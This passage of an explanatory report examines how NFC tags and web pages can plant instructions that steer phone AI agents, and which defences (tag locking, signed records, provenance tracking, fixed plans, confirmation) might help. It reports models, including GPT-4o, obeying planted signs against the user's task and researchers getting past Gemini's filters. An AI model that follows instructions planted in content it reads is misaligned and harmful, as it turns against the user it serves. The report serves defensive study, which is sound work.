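The success rates are also a poor match for a tag, because they are averages over eight or nine places where researchers planted text. The 0.822 figure even includes attacks on the agent's own planning guide, which a tag has no known way to alter. With only the web-page tests, where rates ranged from 0.60 to 1.00, the calculation gives 0.060 to 0.100. With only the tests in which a window from another app interrupted the task, where rates ranged from 0 to 0.60, it gives 0 to 0.060. The first range fits a visitor who asks the agent to read the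 museum's page, and the second fits a page that interrupts other work.

An agent's exposure to the page and the attack's success may also be linked. If a visitor asks the agent to deal with whatever the tag opens, the agent is more likely to see the page and has more reason to follow the instructions on it. Multiplying an average exposure rate by an average success rate would not account for this link. Different models, a more persistent attacker or a confirmation step could also change the result.

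Finally, the sum counts only taps on hostile tags. Estimating the risk of an ordinary tap also requires knowing what share of tapped tags are hostile, which nobody appears to have measured.

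## How do instructions on a tag differ from instructions on a web page?

An instruction on a tag can reach only phones that come within a few centimetres of it, while one on a web page can reach any agent that opens the page. A tag also holds much less text than a page. But software can't check who wrote an ordinary tag, and whoever placed it knows where people will scan it and can guess what they want. Many of these differences disappear if the tag holds a link, because the instruction is then on a web page.

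### Reach and capacity

A tag behind the museum's poster affects only the visitors who tap it, so an attacker who wanted to reach ten museums would have to visit all ten. Maruyama and colleagues mention an experiment at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where the group Wall of Sheep put up posters inviting people to find its buttons and scan them for discounts. About 50 attendees scanned tags that could have been malicious. That is a tiny audience by web standards, though these attendees had more reason than most people to be careful.

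Instructions on a web page can reach an agent without anyone going to a particular physical place. The agent may find the page through a search without the user knowing that it exists, and one operator can put the same text on thousands of pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, which belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, websites).

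The chipmaker NXP's data sheet, *NTAG213/215/216* (2015), lists the capacities of three common tag chips, and its current product page, updated in December 2025, gives the same figures. *NXP NTAG216*, by wakdev, which makes an app for reading and writing tags, converts these capacities into characters of text.

| Chip | User memory | Approximate length of text |
|---|---|---|
| NTAG213 | 144 bytes | 130 characters |
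| NTAG215 | 504 bytes | 480 characters |
| NTAG216 | 888 bytes | 850 characters |

Some chips hold more. Dragusin (2021), in *The ABCs of NFC chip security*, describes one with 64 kilobits of memory, or about 8,000 bytes.

Even the largest of these is much smaller than a web page, but a small memory gives little protection because an instruction can be short. The printed texts that steered some models in *Devil in the Lens* had at most 15 words, or very roughly 90 characters.

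### How long an instruction lasts

NXP rates its chips to keep their data for at least ten years, so in practice a tag lasts until someone inspects or removes it, which can take months. *Clear Channel's NFC Mistake* (2013) describes tags on advertising posters that led only to a holding page. A commenter reported that the tags had been on most bus stops in Cardiff for about half a year. A company that leaves its own tags pointing to a useless page for that long probably isn't checking them often.

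Planted text on the web can last just as long. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older Internet Archive copies of the pages that held instructions in October 2025. Of the copies from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained planted instructions. This overstates how long a typical instruction lasts, because the researchers started with the ones that had survived until October. When they revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements were gone.

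The bigger difference is that a web page can be changed remotely. Its author can revise it whenever an attack fails, and the hosting company can delete it for every reader at once. Someone who stored text on a tag must return to the tag to revise it, and the museum must find the tag to remove it.

### Who wrote it?

A web address contains a domain, such as the museum's own. When the connection is encrypted, the browser also checks a certificate, which shows that the server it has reached controls that domain. The certificate doesn't prove that the domain's owner is honest, but software can compare the domain with the one it expects. In a Swiss parking fraud, criminals sent drivers to a convincing copy of a payment page, and according to *Week 43*, a bulletin from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), only the web address showed that the page was fake. Drivers may overlook the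 address, but a program can check it on every visit.

A domain is less informative about who wrote an instruction when outsiders can write on the site. Khodayari and colleagues attributed 80.6% of the Common Crawl instructions to the site's operator. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had supplied, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. For roughly a fifth of the instructions, the domain would have identified a site whose operator hadn't written them.

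An ordinary tag has no equivalent of a web page's domain. NXP's chips have a serial number and an "originality signature", which helps a buyer check that the chip is genuine, but neither identifies who wrote the data. Signed tags exist, but an ordinary tag's credibility comes from the object it is stuck to. Dragusin writes that people tend to trust the business that put a tag up, and also found that most tags reach buyers with insecure default settings. A stranger may therefore be able to rewrite a tag and exploit people's trust in the business.

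A phone agent that reads a tag on a museum's poster can't see the poster, so the museum's name on it shouldn't make the agent trust the tag more. If the tag holds a link, the agent's software can at least check the page's domain, but text stored on the tag gives it nothing to check.

### Text on the tag or a link to a page

| | Text stored on the tag | Page opened by a tag | Page an agent finds online |
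|---|---|---|---|
| Who can encounter it | People who tap the tag | People who tap the tag, and anyone else with the address | Anyone |
| Room for text | The chip's memory | No practical limit | No practical limit |
| How its author revises it | By returning to the tag | Remotely | Remotely |
| How someone else stops it | By removing the tag | By removing the tag or taking down the page | By taking down the page |
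| What software can check | Nothing on an ordinary tag | The page's domain | The page's domain |
| What its author knows about the reader | Location | Location | Probably an interest in the page's topic |

The case in the middle column gives an attacker most of the advantages of both channels, and Android also handles it most readily. Text stored on a tag reaches an agent only if an app displays it.

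Models might be more likely to follow a planted instruction when it reaches them as plain text. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise the same 100 web pages, each supplied in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML code, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the page and 0.2% with the server's raw response. The researchers explain the difference by saying that plain text strips out the signs that an instruction was hidden. Long inputs also caused many runs with HTML and raw responses to fail, which lowered those two rates.

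An app that displays a tag's text would show it without any of those signs. But text on a tag isn't hidden in a page, so the result probably doesn't carry over to tags.

All four rates are far below the 60% to 100% that Deivasigamani and colleagues measured for web pages. That team adapted its instructions to the user's task and tested them on working phone agents. Khodayari and colleagues used instructions that website authors had published. Many were generic, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of what they found. Someone who copied a stock phrase onto a tag would probably succeed much less often than the laboratory figures suggest.

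Much of the planted text on the web would also never appear on a phone's screen. Khodayari and colleagues had 15,387 instructions in total after adding results from two other search services. About 70% were in places a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code or the headers a server sends with a page, and the researchers confirmed only 236 as visible to a person. A phone agent that works from the screen would presumably miss the headers and comments, but some hidden text in the body of a page might still enter the accessibility tree.

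### What the place reveals

Advertisers already use tags to learn where people are. *How not to run an interactive advertising campaign* (2013) describes stickers beside a train's doors whose NFC tag and QR code each had its own tracking address. The writer guessed that every carriage had a separate code.

Knowing the place also helps an attacker guess what the reader wants. *Devil in the Lens*, a study of AI models in smart glasses, makes this argument about printed text. People near stairs tend to ask whether the way is safe, and people near an exit sign tend to ask for directions. The researchers assumed that an attacker knew the type of place but not the user's question, and selected texts that worked across many of the questions people might ask there. These texts did better than lower-scoring alternatives, but the comparison doesn't show whether they did better because they fit the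 place or because they were better worded in general.

A visitor at the museum's entrance probably wants opening hours, tickets or directions to an exhibit. The person who wrote the tag would therefore have some of the information that Jin and colleagues' system used to tailor text to a user's task. This is an inference, and it fails whenever the agent is doing something unrelated, such as answering the visitor's email.

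A web author can make a similar guess from a page's topic, since people who read about a museum's opening hours may be planning a visit. Someone who places a tag at the museum's door also knows that the person scanning it is there at that moment.

### Printed signs that steered robots

Experiments with printed signs provide the closest evidence on instructions attached to a place. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a sign could change the decisions of vehicles controlled by a model that interprets images, either GPT-4o or the smaller, open-weight InternVL2.5 8B. A language model suggested short phrases, and a search program then chose the phrase and colours that worked best across many pictures of the same kind of scene.

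In the physical experiment, a vehicle blocked the path of a small robotic car, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers put a printed sign either on the vehicle or beside it and counted how often the model told the car to go ahead.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

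This is stronger evidence than many attack rates because the "no sign" column shows how often the models made the same mistake without a sign. Those mistakes account for a good part of the attack's apparent success against InternVL. In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that the car might hit something, but it still followed the sign.

Burbano and colleagues also tested three tasks with altered images: choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing, driving, and finding a particular car from the air. On the pictures used to design the signs, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o ranged from 72.8% for landing to 92.0% for finding the car. In a separate flight simulation, the drone always chose the safer roof when there was no sign, but chose the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign.

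The landing test gives some idea of how much an attacker needs to know in advance. Signs designed for a single picture worked 84.4% of the time on that picture but only 48.4% on new ones. Signs designed for a range of pictures worked 72.8% of the time on those pictures and 71.4% on new ones. If tags work similarly, knowing the type of place might be nearly as useful as knowing the exact situation, but nobody has tested this with a tag.

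In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) also assumed that the attacker couldn't see the user's question. They tested ten models and reported success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation and over 80% on a real ground vehicle.

*Devil in the Lens* found lower and much more varied success rates with real photographs. With the text one metre away, rates ranged from 7.1% for a small Qwen model to 66.7% for the largest one tested. The largest model's rate fell to 28.6% at 2.5 metres.

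Distance and lighting wouldn't affect a tag in the same way as a sign, because a phone that is close enough receives the data exactly as stored. But the attacker would have less control over how the text looked, since the receiving app would choose the typeface and colours. Colour mattered in the landing test, where GPT-4o followed well-chosen phrases in plain colours 25.5% of the time, against 72.8% with optimised colours. An agent that reads the accessibility tree wouldn't receive the colours. The percentages from signs are therefore a poor guide to how often models would follow instructions on tags, though the experiments do show that models can follow text left in a physical place by someone who doesn't know what the user will ask.

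Burbano and colleagues consider whether a robot should accept instructions only from authenticated sources. They think this could work in a home with a few known people, but not on a public street, where a road worker may hold up a sign that a vehicle needs to obey. The problem is easier for a visitor's agent at the museum, because it can usually answer the question without following instructions in whatever the tag opened.

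### How common are malicious tags?

The security company Kaspersky (2026) blocked 35,600 NFC-related attacks on Android phones between January and April, up from just over 12,300 in the same months of 2025. All of them involved malicious apps that relay payment-card data, not instructions stored on tags. In one version, criminals persuade the victim to install an app and hold a bank card against the phone, which sends them the card's data. In the other, the infected phone imitates the criminals' card at a cash machine, and the victim unknowingly deposits money into the criminals' account.

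*Platební kartu máte v ruce, přesto s ní podvodník vybírá peníze* (Novák, 2026) and a Czech police warning describe the first version, which usually begins with a call from someone posing as a bank employee. Neither version involves a spoofed tag. Kaspersky's figures count attacks that its own software blocked, not people who lost money.

There are warnings about malicious tags, but apparently no well-documented crime involving them. Shannon Williams (2024), in *Kaspersky warns of increasing threats from tampered NFC tags*, reports Kaspersky's concern that criminals might rewrite or replace tags in stations and cafes, but mentions no incident. *Go Phish! Week #16*, a newsletter from the security company GoldPhish, claims that fraudsters in Europe put NFC tags on posters offering festival discounts, but doesn't identify a city, a victim or a police report. Even if the claim is true, the posters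 were the fraudsters' own, so they didn't replace an existing tag.

Rumours about contactless technology also spread easily. In *Don't Lose Sleep Over Those Viral Tap-To-Pay Stickers On Gas Pumps*, Nate Williams (2026) looked into viral videos about stickers that supposedly stole drivers' payment details. There were no verified reports of theft, and the stickers simply replaced faded logos.

However, criminals do tamper with printed QR codes. The Police Service of Northern Ireland has warned drivers that fraudsters put false codes over real ones on parking meters, and that people who entered their card details found unauthorised transactions. In Switzerland, the NCSC's *Be careful when scanning* calls this a common scam. Action Fraud, then the UK's fraud-reporting service, found that QR fraud happened most often in car parks, according to a statement reproduced by Buxted Parish Council. Another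 council's notice, *Fake QR Code Stickers* (2025), puts UK losses from QR scams of all kinds at over £3.5 million in a year.

These cases weaken the argument that criminals won't bother to visit a physical object. They may prefer QR codes, which need only a printer and work with any phone camera. People at a parking meter already expect to pay, which would also help a scam that used an NFC tag. The lack of known NFC cases may therefore be due more to QR codes being cheaper than to any protection in NFC.

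There are at least counts of planted instructions on the web. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) cites Khodayari and colleagues for a rate of roughly 13 instructions per million pages, which includes instructions found through two search services in addition to Common Crawl. Common Crawl alone gives about 10 instructions per million addresses, on about 8 pages per million. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the study found hidden text aimed at AI systems in about 16 of every million issues, pull requests and comments, but only a small minority of it was hostile.

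Many instructions on ordinary websites aren't hostile either. Khodayari and colleagues classed about 4,000 as attempts to protect a site's data, about 3,000 as ways of detecting AI visitors, and about 1,500 as attempts to manipulate someone's reputation. Google also searched Common Crawl and found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to promote a business. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals and judged the attacks unsophisticated.

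Researchers can survey web pages by downloading an archive, but they would have to scan each tag in person. Victims might not notice an attack either, or might remember only that a strange page had opened. The absence of documented attacks suggests that malicious tags are rare, but it is weaker evidence than a search of a billion web pages would be.

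## Which defences work against tags, against planted instructions, or against both?

No single defence covers the whole route from a tag to an agent's action. Locking or signing a tag makes it harder to tamper with, but doesn't stop someone from sticking another over it or planting text on the page it opens. Defences inside the agent work the same way whether hostile text arrives through a tag, an email or a search, so they do more to reduce the risk. Asking the user to confirm any consequential action comes closest to working against both tags and planted instructions, because it applies however the attack began. But the strictest agent-side defences make agents much less useful, and there appears to be no published test of any of them with a tag.

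### Locking a tag

The museum can lock its tag so that nobody can rewrite it. NXP divides the memory of its common chips into small areas, each with a lock bit. Setting the bit makes that area permanently read-only. If the museum later moved its web page, it would need a new tag, unless it could redirect visitors from the old address.

The same chips offer a 32-bit password that, once the owner sets it, keeps strangers from writing to the tag but still lets the owner change it. Dragusin compared a dozen tags, and none of those with documented default settings came permanently locked. Dragusin recommends locking tags before installing them in public places such as libraries and supermarkets. An attacker who finds an unlocked tag could rewrite it and then lock it, forcing the owner to replace it.

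An attacker can still cover or swap a locked tag. The lock is a setting in the museum's own chip, and a visitor's phone has no record of which chip belongs behind the poster, so it reads whichever one responds. Museum staff would have to inspect the poster to find the substitute.

### Chips that prove they are genuine

Some chips let a server check that they are not copies. NXP's *NTAG 424 DNA and NTAG 424 DNA TagTamper features and hints* (2025) describes a chip that produces a different web address at every tap. The address can include the chip's serial number, a counter that goes up by one each time, and a short code that the chip calculates with a secret key. The museum's server has the same key, so it can repeat the calculation. A correct code and a higher counter than before indicate that someone has just tapped the museum's own chip. The visitor doesn't need a special app.

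This protects the museum better than the visitor, because the server checks the code only after the phone has opened the address. If someone has swapped the chip for an ordinary one that leads elsewhere, the phone contacts a different server and the museum's server never receives a code to check. NXP's suggested uses, such as detecting counterfeit goods and confirming that a visitor was present, mostly benefit whoever issued the tag.

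An app on the phone could check the chip before opening anything, but it would need the secret key, which would be hard to protect in an app that anyone can download. NXP's *NTAG X DNA* describes a newer chip that supports public-key cryptography, which lets an app check the chip without knowing its secret. But visitors would still have to scan the tag with that app, and Android opens ordinary web links without waiting for such a check.

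### Signed records

A tag's owner can also sign the data. NFC Forum's *Signature Record Type Definition* (2020) defines a record that holds a digital signature for other records on the tag, with certificates that identify the signer. Software that checks the signature can detect changes to the signed data. With one of the standard's stronger algorithms, the signature takes up 64 bytes, nearly half the user memory of NXP's smallest common chip, not counting any certificates.

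A signature helps only if the phone requires one, checks it, and has a way to decide which signers to trust. The NFC Forum warns that an attacker could delete the signature or attach a new one. A phone that accepts unsigned tags would treat a tag with a deleted signature as an ordinary tag. A new signature might be mathematically valid but belong to a stranger. The standard doesn't specify how to verify or revoke certificates.

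Google's description of tag dispatch doesn't mention a signature check, so an Android phone would presumably open the museum's link the same way whether the signature was valid, forged or missing.

Signed records have also had technical flaws. *An attack on signed NFC records and some necessary revisions* discusses a 2011 attack by Roland and colleagues, who found a way to modify data on a signed tag by exploiting the field that specifies how to interpret a record's type. The NFC Forum has since declared the original signature format obsolete and tells devices to ignore it. In *Handling the NDEF signature record type in a secure manner*, Korak and Wilfinger (2012) used their own Android app to show that signed tags could still be insecure if software handled the data carelessly.

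Even a sound signature shows only who wrote the data. It doesn't cover the chip, so an exact copy of the data on another tag would pass the same check. The museum's signed link could also lead to a page that includes a stranger's comment. A signature would be most useful for text stored directly on a tag, where software otherwise has nothing to check.

### What Android's controls leave open

Android's controls, including the "Launch via NFC" list and the new permission in Android 17, determine which app receives a tag and what may send that app an NFC intent. They don't check whether the tag's text is safe for a model to read, and they allow a permitted browser to open a malicious page in response to a genuine scan.

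A filter could check the address before the browser opens it. *Android Browser Exploit Prevention Using NFC Tag Filtering*, a master's thesis by Thomas (2019), proposed an Android app that checks addresses from tags against a blacklist of malicious ones. Thomas also considered checking each tag with a server, but objected that users would have to register and sign in, which would spoil the convenience of NFC. A blacklist doesn't require users to sign in, but it can miss new malicious addresses, and it wouldn't help if the hostile text were on a reputable website.

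Android's unused "Open link?" dialog would let the user see the address before the page opened. But an agent working on the ordinary screen might press the button to continue its task. To make sure the user decides, Android would have to stop the agent from answering the dialog.

Google has also announced a hardware-isolated vault for the personal data that assistants use, which should keep the data safe even if an attacker takes over the operating system (Ang and Jiang, 2026, *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*). Planted instructions are a different problem, because they mislead a program that already has permission to use the data.

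### Four goals for a phone agent

Deivasigamani and colleagues set out four security goals for phone agents. These goals can be applied to the case of the visitor who asks when the museum closes and then touches the phone to the tag.

| Goal | What it requires | At the museum |
|---|---|---|
| Intent integrity | Content the agent reads can't quietly change the user's objective | The task remains finding the closing time |
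| Data-instruction separation | Text from apps is data unless the user authorises it as a source of instructions | The agent can report what is on the page but doesn't obey it |
| Provenance awareness | The agent tracks which app and part of the interface supplied the text | The agent keeps a note that the text came from a page opened by a tag |
| Action authorization | The agent takes only the actions that the request needs | The agent doesn't buy a ticket or open the settings |

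Throughout the task, the agent therefore needs to keep a record of the visitor's original request and of the fact that the page came from a tag. If the page contains an instruction to change the visitor's delivery address, the agent's software could compare that action with the original request about closing times, find them unrelated, and block the change. The record that the page came from a tag would be another reason to treat the instruction as suspicious.

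Deivasigamani and colleagues recommend that agents record the source of every item on the screen and whether the user could see it. When the source is a tag, Android would probably have to supply that information, because it detects when the phone reads a tag and the agent can't tell this from the page.

Labelling text with its provenance, or where it came from, doesn't block anything by itself, because a model can still follow instructions labelled as coming from a stranger's tag. The label is more useful when ordinary software enforces a rule based on it, for example that text from a tag can never determine who receives a message.

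The record of the text's source also has to stay with the text when the agent copies or summarises it. In an agent with several components, one might read the museum's page and pass a summary to another that plans the next step. If the summary omits the source, a stranger's instruction can look like the first component's own advice. Deivasigamani and colleagues therefore want any subgoal that came from outside content to stay marked as untrusted, and the component that carries out actions to check each one independently.

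The paper doesn't test these recommendations. Its closest experiment measured the effect of adding screenshots, which might help an agent notice text that is hidden from the user. With Qwen on MobileRun, screenshots reduced attack success from 0.55 to 0.43 without a planning stage and from 0.58 to 0.51 with one, but the results with Gemma were inconsistent. Comparing the screenshot with the accessibility tree might expose hidden text, but it wouldn't catch an instruction planted in plain view on the museum's page.

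### Keeping the plan away from the page

Developers can try to separate instructions from data within the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Both are easy to add, but they depend on the model responding as intended.

A stricter approach is to build the separation into the agent's software. In CaMeL, one part of the system plans the task from the user's request, and untrusted text can't change the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure on the AgentDojo test than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or tool filtering, which limits the agent to the tools its task needs. The loss of usefulness was comparatively modest.

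The drawback is much greater for an agent that operates a screen, because it normally has to look at each screen before choosing the next tap. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes NOVA, a system that writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for expected situations. A separate model then supplies details from the screen, such as a button's position, but it can't add steps to the plan.

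With NOVA, frontier models kept at most 57% of their usual performance on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19%, so planning in advance doesn't always reduce performance. There is no equivalent figure for phones, where the loss could be larger or smaller.

Fixing the agent's plan in advance limits what the agent can do, but doesn't make the information it uses correct. For the museum visitor, the plan might be to read the closing time and report it. A planted instruction to buy a ticket would fail because the plan has no step for buying one, but a false page could still supply the wrong closing time. If the visitor had asked for a ticket, the plan would include a purchase, and a false page might supply the wrong seller.

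This approach still has an important advantage over training a model to resist attacks, because the protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the text. Jin and colleagues found that attacks that adapted to the agent's behaviour succeeded more often than human-written ones against the three agents they tested. A defence tested only against fixed attacks may therefore look better than it is.

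Filters that search for suspicious wording can also block harmless text. When Google (2026) searched the web for phrases common in planted instructions, most of the matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. A simple filter might block the museum's page if it described an exhibition on computer security. Google used Gemini to judge the intent of the matches, which should reduce false alarms but again relies on a model's judgement.

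### Permissions and confirmation

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the harm it can do if it follows a planted instruction. If the agent has no access to the user's email account, a hostile page can't make it send messages from that account. But these limits don't protect the apps that the agent needs for its task, and a general-purpose assistant needs many apps.

A rule can also be too strict, like the check in Ahn and Lee's experiment that blocked legitimate messages along with hostile ones. Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest a narrower rule that applies when an agent switches between apps in a way that doesn't fit its task. If an agent opened Android's settings while summarising a web page, for instance, its software would check a policy or ask the user before continuing. This should interrupt fewer legitimate tasks, but nobody has measured how many attacks it would stop.

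User confirmation can stop an attack at the last step, whether the text came from a tag or anywhere else. It works badly if users don't understand what they're being asked to approve, as SafeBreach showed with Gemini. People may also approve requests out of habit if an agent asks too often.

A useful confirmation would show the action, the recipient, any cost and the source of those details. If the museum visitor asks for a ticket and the agent finds a seller on the page, the confirmation could show the seller's name and note that the details came from a page opened by a tag. Ordinary software should write this message from the pending action, because a misled model might describe the action incorrectly.

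### What Google says it does

In 2025 Google described five layers of protection for Gemini, in addition to training the model on hostile examples. Classifiers look for planted instructions, and reminders tell the model to keep to the user's task. Gemini also removes suspicious web addresses and risky formatting, asks users to confirm some actions, and notifies them about threats it has dealt with. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* notes that SafeBreach's researchers got past several layers of filters by combining techniques.

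Google's help page lists further safeguards for Gemini's control of phone apps. Gemini may hand control to the user to enter passwords or payment details, sign in, create an account or complete a transaction. It also "aims to" ask before sending messages or changing details such as a delivery address. Google restricts it to the apps and actions relevant to the task.

Handing control to the user is a stronger defence than asking for a yes or no, because the user performs the final step. The user still has to notice if the agent has prepared the wrong order. Google says only that Gemini "may" pause, and it warns that the safeguards don't guarantee protection against all risks. It also tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases.

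Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* adds that Gemini starts automating a task only when the user tells it to, and that a notification the user can't dismiss shows when Gemini is working. Google also plans to list which assistants were active over the previous 24 hours and which apps they used. This list could help a user spot an attack, but perhaps only after the harm is done.

The same statement promises new Android safeguards against prompt injection, similar to those in Chrome. 9to5Google's *Google explains Gemini in Chrome’s agentic browsing security, protections* describes Chrome's defences as a mix of deterministic ones, which apply fixed rules, and probabilistic ones, which can miss an attack. The combination is sensible, but Google gives no attack success rates for Gemini controlling phone apps with these safeguards in place.

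Gemini's most useful protection against tags in particular may be its virtual display, because a page opened by a tag would probably never appear there. Google doesn't present the display as a defence against tags.

### Does a tap mean open, read or act?

Touching a phone to a tag could count as the user's consent to open the tag's contents, to let an agent read them, or to let the agent act on them.

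Of the actions a tap might be taken as consent to, opening the tag's address is the easiest to justify. Someone who holds a phone against a poster usually wants the page it advertises, and an extra question would be a nuisance. This reasoning fails for a hidden tag, and even with a visible one the user hasn't seen the address they are agreeing to open.

The case for letting the agent read a page opened by a tag depends on what the user has asked it to do. A visitor who asks for the closing time and then touches the tag is effectively pointing the agent to the answer, and it would be little help if it refused to read the page. If the agent is answering email when the page appears, the touch is much weaker evidence that the user wants it to read anything. Even in the first case, the visitor is offering the page as information and hasn't agreed to let the agent follow instructions on it.

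There are also reasons to let a touch authorise an action. Someone might put a tag beside the bed to turn off the lights, and wouldn't want to confirm this every night. For a person with limited use of their hands, each extra step could be a burden. People already pay in shops by holding a phone to a terminal.

But a shopper normally knows roughly what the payment is for and how much it will be. When a user taps a stranger's tag, whoever wrote the tag chooses the action, and the user may find out only afterwards what it was. Google treats some taps as consent, such as tapping an on-screen suggestion to share data with an app, but the user can see that suggestion first.

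A deliberate touch is therefore a reasonable basis for opening a page, and for having the agent read it if the user has asked a question that the page might answer. It shouldn't authorise the agent to act on a stranger's instructions. The bedside tag could be an exception if the user had approved the action in advance and the phone could verify the chip. The permission would then come from the user's earlier instruction, and the touch would only determine when the agent acted on it.
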